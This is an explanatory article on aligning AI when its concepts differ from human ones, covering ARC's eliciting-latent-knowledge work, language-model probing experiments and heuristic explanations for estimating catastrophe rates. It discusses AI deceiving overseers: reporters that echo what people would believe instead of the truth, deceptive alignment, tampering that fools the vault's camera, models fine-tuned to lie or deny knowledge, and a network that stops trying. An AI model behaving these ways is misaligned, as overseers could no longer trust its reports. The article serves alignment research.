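# AI alignment without shared concepts: eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic explanations and guaranteed safe AI

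## What it means for people and AI systems to share concepts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of this work assumes that the systems have concepts corresponding to human ones. For example, a request to keep a diamond safe works only if something inside the system corresponds to the diamond. Programmers train the system on data rather than specifying its concepts by hand, and afterwards they find out, as far as they can, which concepts it has formed. Researchers pursuing several agendas study how to build safe AI even if those concepts turn out to be very unlike human ones.

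Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by measuring the network's error on some examples, calculating which small change to each weight would reduce the error, making those changes and repeating. When a trained network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and any information it has extracted from the input must be somewhere in them. The input distribution is the range of inputs a network receives and how often it receives each. Gradient descent corrects errors only on the training inputs, which can be quite different from the inputs the network receives in use.

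### Ontologies

In AI alignment, an ontology is the set of concepts and variables that a person or an AI uses to model the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a person guarding a diamond, who keeps track of one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". An AI might instead have a separate variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is at that point. The two ontologies share no variables, but it is easy to translate from the AI's to the person's by finding the points that contain the diamond and checking which of the person's values covers them.

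Translation can also fail when the AI's model changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of programming an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is unusually easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the AI's model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A programmer can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. But if the AI moves to a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, there are no type-6 objects, and the rule finds no diamond. A person in the same position would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamond. Yudkowsky knew of no candidate formula that would make an AI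 do the same. Even without new physics, any discovery of a more efficient way to represent diamonds inside the model would also break the rule.

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI's model correspond to a given human concept. It becomes hard under an ontology mismatch, where the AI's internal concepts do not correspond to human ones in any simple way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* and described the paper's core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The AI's concepts might be lower-level than ours. For example, it might reason about atoms where people reason about solid bodies. Its concepts might also be higher-level. An AI could forecast the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.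 Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which a network's computations are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and have no short description that a person would recognise as a concept.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure leads most capable learners, human or artificial, to largely the same high-level concepts. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum states, so an AI that serves human purposes has to locate trees and people in whatever model it has. This task, called ontology identification, becomes much easier if the hypothesis is true. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims.

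Abstractability is about the physical world. For most systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. In an idealised box of gas, collisions scramble the positions and velocities of the particles so thoroughly that little remains to be known except the energy, the number of particles and the volume. In symbols, let X be the full state of a system, Y the state of things far from it, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction when

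P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who already has the summary cannot predict Y any better by learning the rest of X.

Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of learners form and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the further claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Any of these claims could hold without the others. The world might compress well into summaries that people don't use, because human senses and needs pick out different ones. Or human concepts might be good summaries that an AI with other sensors and far more memory doesn't need. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. For convergence, he hopes for theorems stating which learners will form which abstractions in which environments, though he expects to need experiments to find out what the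 theorems should be. He proposes testing abstractability by running a detailed simulation of a realistic system and computing how much information reaches its distant parts. Human-compatibility then depends on whether a person recognises the resulting summaries. To test convergence, he would train networks in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the networks.

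*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a less ambitious alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis, using an analogy from evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both had to swim fast through water. But that body requires a backbone, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same seas with a completely different shape. On this view, learners under similar pressures in similar environments will form similar concepts, but a change in a learner's architecture or training can undo the agreement. The essay's hypothesis therefore gives less reason than Wentworth's to trust that two learners will continue to share a concept they share today.

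### How sharing can fail by degrees

The hypothesis can be partly true, and the ways of falling short of it are different enough to need separate treatment.

An AI might lack a human concept. In a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Yudkowsky suggested "easy to understand" as a possible example. Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and an AI with no experience of effort might have no such category. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven families of methods works on them, and have nothing that matches the human concept, though Yudkowsky would not be astonished to find a match.

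The AI might also contain the concept in a tangled form. In Wentworth's extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit inside the AI. If the hypothesis failed, he would instead expect a translation that fits but is very long. Pointing the AI at the concept would then take very high precision, and a small error would leave it aimed at something else.

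A third possibility, close to what Yudkowsky expects, is that everyday concepts match and evaluative ones do not. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects less agreement on concepts tied to action, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever uses them. He counts human values and corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) as reflective concepts. If he is right, an AI could answer accurately where the diamond is and still have no concept that matches what its owners consider a good outcome.

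The hardest failure to notice is an AI concept that matches ours only on familiar cases, because testing more of those cases doesn't reveal the difference. For example, an AI's category "diamond" might cover anything that passes the tests jewellers have used so far, which would make no difference on ordinary stones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the same possibility for goodness, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 as the example. The model's notion of the good may overlap heavily with the human one but still diverge from it when a strong optimiser, searching for whatever scores highest on the model's notion, reaches cases that nobody had considered.

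### Predicting how people use a word, and thinking in the concept

An AI can have complete information about how people use a word without using the corresponding concept in its own reasoning. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a model that simulates every molecule of a forest. The model can predict anything that depends on trees, including what a forester in the simulation would say about them, since the forester also consists of molecules. Yet it has no variable for "tree". Finding a tree in the model requires an embedding, which specifies which part or function of the model's state is the tree. Wentworth applies the same argument to human values. A good enough predictor of people must somewhere contain what people value, and the hard part is locating it. The embedding would be simple if the concept corresponded to the activation of a single neuron, or to a direction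 in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several activations.

A language model that correctly predicts how people will use "honest" in any sentence may have a concept of honesty that it also uses to reach its own conclusions, or it may only have a very good model of what people say. Christiano and colleagues fear that as models become harder to understand, it will become unclear which of the two explains their output.

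A model asked whether a stone is a diamond might use its own concept of a diamond or predict what people would call the stone. When people judge correctly, both methods give the same answer, so the model's answers don't show which one it is using. The answers differ when people would be wrong. For example, a model might have enough information to identify a fake diamond that would fool every jeweller. It would report a fake if it used its own concept, but a diamond if it predicted people's judgment. Human overseers most need the right answer in these cases because they have no other way to get it.

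Christiano and colleagues accept skill at predicting people's words as sufficient evidence that a model understands a question. In their view, a model that can predict how people would clarify "diamond" under almost any hypothetical has what it needs to know what they are asking. If such a model gives a wrong answer, it is hard to attribute the error to a misunderstanding of the language.

### Why current methods lean on shared concepts

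Three common ways of steering an AI rely on it sharing concepts with people. In training on human labels, people mark examples as good or bad and gradient descent fits the network to those labels. This carries over to new cases only if the network has learned the concept that guided the labellers. Interpretability researchers read a network's activations, which must contain something a person can recognise. Instructions in ordinary language work only if the words connect with the concepts that drive the AI's actions. Wentworth argues that in the extreme case where human concepts cannot be translated at all, robust instruction-following is impossible and interpretability offers at best rough correlations that fail in new situations. He adds that a capable AI would realise that its goals were bound to diverge from its overseers' and would have reason to hide this. That would be a form of deceptive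 alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves other goals, and stops when it no longer does.

### Worst-case and average-case research

How seriously researchers should take a possible mismatch depends partly on the kind of research they do. Average-case researchers study what networks tend to learn in practice and judge a method by how well it works on those networks. Worst-case researchers reject a method as soon as anyone finds one coherent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes his work as alternating between thinking up an alignment method and thinking up a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. He also counts a method as a failure if it costs too much to compete with unsafe AI.

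"Plausible" is a generous standard, but it does exclude some stories. One of Christiano's involved an AI that predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, so it never needs an explicit link between atoms and the things people care about. This story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. In his revised version, the AI reasons more coarsely, in variables that are simple but alien to people. He found no contradiction in that version, so it is a counterexample to the method he was examining. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives every such story at 25 to 50 per cent. He considers the attempt worthwhile partly because inventing one failure is quicker than characterising what networks do, and partly because a method that survives should work whatever future AI looks like.

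Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares worst-case assumptions about AI with those in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a scheme that withstands constant spying will withstand anything milder. He argues that worst-case assumptions are also right when something is searching for weak points. For example, a misaligned AI choosing actions to get past ten human checkers will probably find one they miss. But gradient descent does not select networks for the harm they will do, so if some of the networks it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are. If half were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about one half.

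The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to an average-case claim, since it is about most capable learners. It could be true and still leave the worst-case problem unsolved, because a method meant to work in the worst case fails if there is even one coherent exception. But a coherent story about an alien ontology is no evidence that such ontologies are likely.

Researchers have taken three approaches to protecting against a mismatch in concepts. Work on eliciting latent knowledge aims to train an AI to report what it knows in human terms, whatever ontology it started from. Work on heuristic explanations doesn't require people to understand the network. Instead, an algorithm uses a formal account of why the network behaves as it does, even if no human can read that account. In guaranteed safe AI, people write down the concepts that matter in a mathematical model of the world and a formal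 statement of what is acceptable. They accept an AI's output only when it comes with a checkable certificate that the output meets that statement.

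## Eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by Christiano and colleagues looks for a training method that would get any AI to report what it knows, including what people cannot check, but does not find one. Most of the report consists of proposed methods, each followed by a scenario in which it fails.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many other sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the video that would follow. People rate how good some forecast videos look, and another network learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose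 forecast gets the highest rating.

The ratings depend only on what the video shows. Actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, can get the same rating as actions that stop a thief. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner might never notice the tampering. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but the owner would still be competing with an AI that searches for ways to fool them. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on the owner winning.

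However, the predictor could forecast a steady picture of the diamond after a theft only if its activations somehow reflected the tampering that keeps the picture steady. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

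### Two reporters with the same loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough for people to see. Developers would use gradient descent to fit the reporter to people's answers, and hope that the reporter also answered honestly about plans nobody can understand.

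To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values from the values of the variables pointing to it. Inference means working out the likely values of unseen variables from the seen ones. The predictor's net might share no variables with the human net.

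One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the values that the predictor has inferred into values of the human variables and reads off the answer. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Let H(v, a) be the answer a person would give after seeing video v and actions a, and let T be the true answer. The human simulator outputs H(v, a). The direct translator outputs T, provided the predictor is right about the vault. If the training set contains only cases that people judge correctly, then H(v, a) = T in all of them. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favor either during gradient descent. They disagree only in cases where people would be wrong, such as a well-hidden theft.

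Human mistakes in the training set favour the simulator, which copies them and so gets a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they saw several ways to reduce it. Training could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than some alternative, and labellers could recheck the few examples with the most influence on the reporter. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would get the same loss.

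### Builder and breaker

Christiano alternates between proposing methods and describing how they could fail. He and his colleagues turn this into a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes how the predictor and the people might think, and a bad reporter that the method might produce in that case. The builder can then ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency.

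A story counts as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor forecasts a normal video because a thief will swap the diamond for a convincing fake. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", it understands the question. A quick swap is plainly a theft, so it would be unambiguously wrong to answer that the diamond is still there. The forecast depends on the fake, which is good evidence that the predictor knows the diamond has gone. The breaker could not use a case in which someone replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, because it would be unclear whether the diamond had gone.

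The builder's method must stay competitive with unsafe AI, so it can use only slightly more computation than ordinary training. This limit determines the outcome of one of the rounds below.

### Collecting better labels

Labels for cases that would fool a viewer would distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, because the human simulator would get those cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to obtain such labels.

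A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A viewer who thinks of three different flaws finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer. The breaker responds with a better simulator, which checks for as many of the hundred flaws as it can. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor misses it too, so the translator does no better in training. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, this simulator will report that nothing is wrong.

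AI assistants could help people learn such facts. Researchers have proposed several ways to train assistants safely, including debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume that these methods work. Gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A competitive method could not use enough computation to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within that limit would then pass every test but miss any tampering that depends on the remaining knowledge.

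Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by using gradient descent to improve people's Bayes net. An algorithm searches through possible changes to the net, estimates how well people would predict the data after each change, and keeps the best one. People who adopted the new net could in principle understand as much as the predictor. This works if the new net adds facts about transistors and keeps the old variables for diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the best net has no such variables. People would then have a model that predicts the video extremely well, but they couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

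This is an ontology mismatch, and it brings the builder back to the original problem of finding the diamond in an unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the task hopeless. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves, but given the code and the resulting video, they might match it to everyday objects within a few years. The right match might even be obvious once someone found it. The builder still needs a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model, which a training process could then reward.

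### Penalising the human simulator

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, it may be possible to separate them by how they compute their answers. Christiano and colleagues try five regularizers for this, which are extra terms in the training loss that favour some networks over others regardless of their answers.

**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a description of the whole human model, while the direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. This suggests penalising long descriptions. If E is a reporter's error, C the length of its description and λ the strength of the penalty, training minimises

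E + λC.

Since E is zero for both reporters, any positive λ selects the shorter one. But the translator's length depends on the predictor and has no obvious limit.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes at each step by simple rules. The predictor models every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain these counts using a few kinds of object, each of which is really a particular pattern of cells. The translator has to store these patterns.

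As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are five kinds of object, each fills a box of n cells, and each cell takes one bit to store. The translator then needs 5n bits. Suppose also that the human simulator needs 10,000 bits to describe how the objects behave and how people infer them.

| Box around each object | Cells (n) | Direct translator (5n bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Penalty selects |
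|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 10,000 | translator |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 10,000 | translator |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 10,000 | simulator |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | simulator |

The penalty switches from favoring the translator to favoring the simulator at n = 2,000, although people's concepts are the same in every row. Training a separate reporter for each kind of object only postpones the switch, because each translator would need n bits and the penalty would favor the simulator once n passed 10,000. In the original example, the simulator also grows with the patterns, but more slowly than the translator, so the penalty can still switch to favoring the simulator.

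A penalty on computation time might favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the inference needed in training is fairly easy. The simulator's computation time is then fixed, while a translator that has to consult many of, say, 10^13 variables in the predictor could take longer. Some inference is certainly hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says, but the predictor cannot read the message either, so a question about it gives the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset with problems that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator, and they considered this one of the more hopeful directions.

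**Downstream variables.** The predictor works out the forecast video last. The translator can use variables computed earlier, such as the diamond's position, but the simulator depends on what the video will show. So the builder penalises reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later tears in view of the camera. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out that the screen tears. The breaker's counterexample is a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it can work out whether the theft will happen. A reporter that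 stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or the human belief can therefore answer earlier than the translator, and it reports that the diamond is safe.

**Working with many predictors.** A translator works with only one predictor and gives nonsense when attached to another. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise working with many predictors. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by making a few spot checks and answering nonsense unless they detect one particular predictor. The checks require a description of that predictor, which may be short even if the predictor is enormous. For example, a simulation of physics can apply the same few laws to a huge number of atoms.

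**Inconsistency.** The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise odd patterns. Suppose that an innocent-looking feature of the AI's actions, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, helps to corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault successfully defends the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the feature does, and give tampering and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance each. The human simulator therefore divides the safe-looking half evenly between the two explanations, and reports each about 25 per cent of the time. It almost never reports both, which is odd because two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time.

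The counterexample is a simulator that adjusts its answers until the pattern disappears. This takes extra computation, but the amount depends mostly on the human model, so for a large enough predictor, simulating may still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues considered this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

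### The 2022 prizes

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published, but it did not have to solve the problem. The organisers describe a further counterexample for each main family of proposals. Most entries explored approaches that the organisers had already considered.

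The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help because they contain a lot of information in a simple form. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. The better entries restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center could defeat these entries only by assuming that a reporter could still find an efficient way to encode information in details that people's observations don't determine.

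Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the direct translator reports both. The human simulator reports the ninth but says the diamond is safe in the tenth. Penalizing sudden changes like this would identify the human simulator, unless the predictor's activations are discontinuous. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the world they describe.

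Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Honest translation might be the simplest option at the start, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of predicting and starts to mix it with the old one. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

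A proposal to extrapolate from human judgments has since reappeared in work on language models. The entrants wanted to train on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful overseers, then ask for the judgment of one much better than any in the series. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model how good the oversight is during training, across a range of qualities, and asking it to satisfy an ideal evaluator when deployed. The Alignment Research Center had already described how such a method might fail. The model may learn how the training labels were produced, and no process that produced them could have involved an ideal overseer, so it could behave badly when asked to satisfy one. This possible failure is enough to reject the method as a worst-case solution, but it doesn't show how often real language models would fail this way.

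### Objections to the framing

The counterexamples model the predictor as a tidy Bayes net, though nobody expects a large neural network to be one. Christiano and colleagues still consider them relevant, because a sound method should not fail just because the predictor happens to be tidy, and they expect a messier predictor to make honest reporting harder. They concede that messiness could affect when the problem appears. For example, a method that fails on a Bayes net with 10^9 parameters might keep working on a real network until it had 10^12.

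A more practical objection is that reporters trained on easy questions may also be honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible, but they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards with little warning. They also think that searching for a worst-case solution is useful even if none is found, because the search produces a list of methods to try. If they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

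Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge in the 2021 report. As evidence that a model knows something, they look for a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and makes its predictions more accurate. They defend this informality by arguing that the failures they describe are clear under any reasonable definition.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an answer as truthful if it states the actual value of a variable, and as honest if it states the value that the AI considers most probable. The paper proves that in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which gives developers a reason to reward true answers. But it also proves that rewarding true answers does not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training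 but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among AIs that perform optimally on the training data may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator. The result for perfect feedback does not show how likely a simulator is, but it supports looking for penalties on a reporter's internal workings, since feedback on answers alone cannot ensure honesty.

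These theorems assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so they do not cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model. This difficulty is serious because the direct translator only makes sense if a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the translation should be, or why there should be one. They avoid the hardest cases by considering only plain questions with clear answers. For example, if people who believed that bad air causes flu asked about bad air, and the AI's model contained only viruses, Christiano and colleagues would not blame the reporter for a confusing answer.

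Even when a correct translation exists, labels may not be enough to identify it. A large predictor has so many activations that some arbitrary combination of them could match every label for "diamond" but have nothing to do with diamonds. The human simulator is only one of many wrong reporters. One response is to have experts study the network's internal structure and train the reporter on their interpretations. Christiano and colleagues see this as closely related to their approach and expect it to meet the same obstacle. If a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, the experts also need a way to choose between rival interpretations.

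### Experiments on language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which a model gives false answers although it could give true ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

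Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Alice's name. There the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to predict either one, much as the SmartVault data fit both reporters. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Bob's name, where the truth and the output often differ.

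The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on Bob's labels gave a lower baseline of 0.53, and probes trained on the correct labels for Alice's prompts gave an upper baseline of 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between the baselines. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent. So these models keep a usable representation of the truth while giving a false answer. An anomaly detector built on the probes could also flag most of Bob's cases.

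The method was less reliable on the later layers of a network, where probes sometimes followed the false output. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, the average recovery fell from 63 to 41 per cent. They also tried contrast-consistent search, a largely unsupervised method that looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions. Such a method is attractive for ELK mainly because it can learn from unlabelled hard questions, but here including them in training made the results worse.

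Later studies used models that hide information in other ways. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave another language model various tools for guessing the secret. The most effective tools used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which requires no access to its activations.

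*MechELK* (2026) searches a model's activations for features that respond strongly to correct answers, then discards those that do not causally affect whether the model expresses the knowledge. It reports an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent, compared with 78.5 for contrast-consistent search and 75.6 for direct probing. The largest gains over contrast-consistent search came on a benchmark of deceptive scenarios. The paper's figures need some care, because it describes a fall in false positives from 28.4 to 12.7 per cent as a 34 per cent reduction, when the reduction is 55 per cent.

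None of these experiments tests a real ontology mismatch. People already have words for the hidden facts, such as whether a sum is correct or whether the user is a woman, and the models learned from human text. The success of simple probes also suggests that the translation from the models' concepts to human ones was short. The worst-case problem concerns predictors for which this translation is longer than a complete description of how people think.

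Such a test is hard to build because the experimenters need to know the right answers. For this reason, Mallen and colleagues avoided questions that human experts can't answer. An artificial world like the Game of Life would avoid this problem because the experimenters could train a predictor on the cells and still check its answers about the objects. But they would have to confirm that the predictor had not formed the human concepts on its own.

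## Explaining neural networks without needing to understand them

A direct translator would have to express a predictor's latent knowledge in human concepts, and nobody has found a way to train one that works in the worst case. ARC's current research tries to avoid the need for translation by looking for heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of a network's behaviour. An algorithm uses such an explanation to estimate some quantity, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic. Because only the algorithm has to process the explanation, it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

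In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return as ARC's executive director, Christiano applied this idea to a network that plays chess but sometimes stops trying to win. The word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. But the estimated chance of the network winning a particular game would be lower if it wasn't trying, because the explanation would include whatever mechanism causes the difference.

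### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how such estimates could help to make an AI safe. Let M be an AI model that turns an input x into an output M(x). Developers build a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector might be a group of language models that spend a long time investigating each output. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs. The catastrophe rate is the average value of the detector's verdict when x comes from D:

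E[C(M(x))].

The developers then run two optimisations at once. One changes D to raise the catastrophe rate, which finds the situations where the model is most dangerous. The other changes the model's weights to lower the rate in those situations.

A model more capable than the detector could fool it, and ARC hasn't settled what the detector should count as bad. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unfamiliar internal reason, might help with the first problem, but ARC has deprioritized it. Most of ARC's work is about reducing the computation needed to measure how often catastrophes happen. If a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will probably not include one that causes it, and the developers will have nothing to correct.

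Knowing the structure of the model and the detector can make the rate much cheaper to estimate. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The catastrophe rate is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or three million in total. Each condition would come up only about once in its million samples, so a careful developer would want several times as many, but the total would still be far below 10¹⁸.

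The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation therefore has to describe correctly how the parts of the model are related. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than three independent conditions, and too extensive for a person to follow.

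An estimator that worked from a network's weights could also help in training against rare events, which may never appear among the sampled inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) propose mechanistic training, which applies gradient descent to the estimate rather than to a loss computed from samples. Lowering the estimated rate of a dangerous event could make it less likely even if it had never happened during training.

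### The presumption of independence

ARC's approach goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general framework for estimating quantities by deduction when no proof is available. Mathematicians already make such estimates informally. For example, near a large number N, about one whole number in every ln N is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability

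1/(ln N)².

Summing this over all N gives an infinite total, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The two events are not quite independent, since N + 2 is odd whenever N is odd. Mathematicians assume independence until someone points out a reason for a correlation like this one, and then revise the estimate.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjecture that whenever a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely by a simple estimate, there is a structural explanation. They call this the no-coincidence principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives the example of a random reversible circuit that returns every input unchanged. A reversible circuit on N bits rearranges the 2^N possible inputs, and a random rearrangement would leave them all in place with probability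 1/(2^N)!. For three bits, that is 1 in 40,320, and the probability falls extremely fast as N grows. If a large circuit returns every input unchanged, there is presumably a reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first half.

A trained neural network also behaves in ways that would be extremely unlikely if its weights were random. For example, it might solve most of the mathematics problems it receives. If the no-coincidence principle is true, there is an explanation for this too.

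### What counts as mechanistic

ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, which roughly means that they are deduced from the structure of the computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but as a working rule, its researchers never assume that untested inputs will behave like tested ones.

Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with a network that takes n bits of input. Suppose a crude explanation suggests that the network's average output is 0 and provides no other information. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Someone who treated the 100 inputs as a random sample would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns

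100/2^n,

because it counts the 100 ones it has found and keeps the explanation's value of 0 for every other input. With n = 20, its estimate is about 0.0001.

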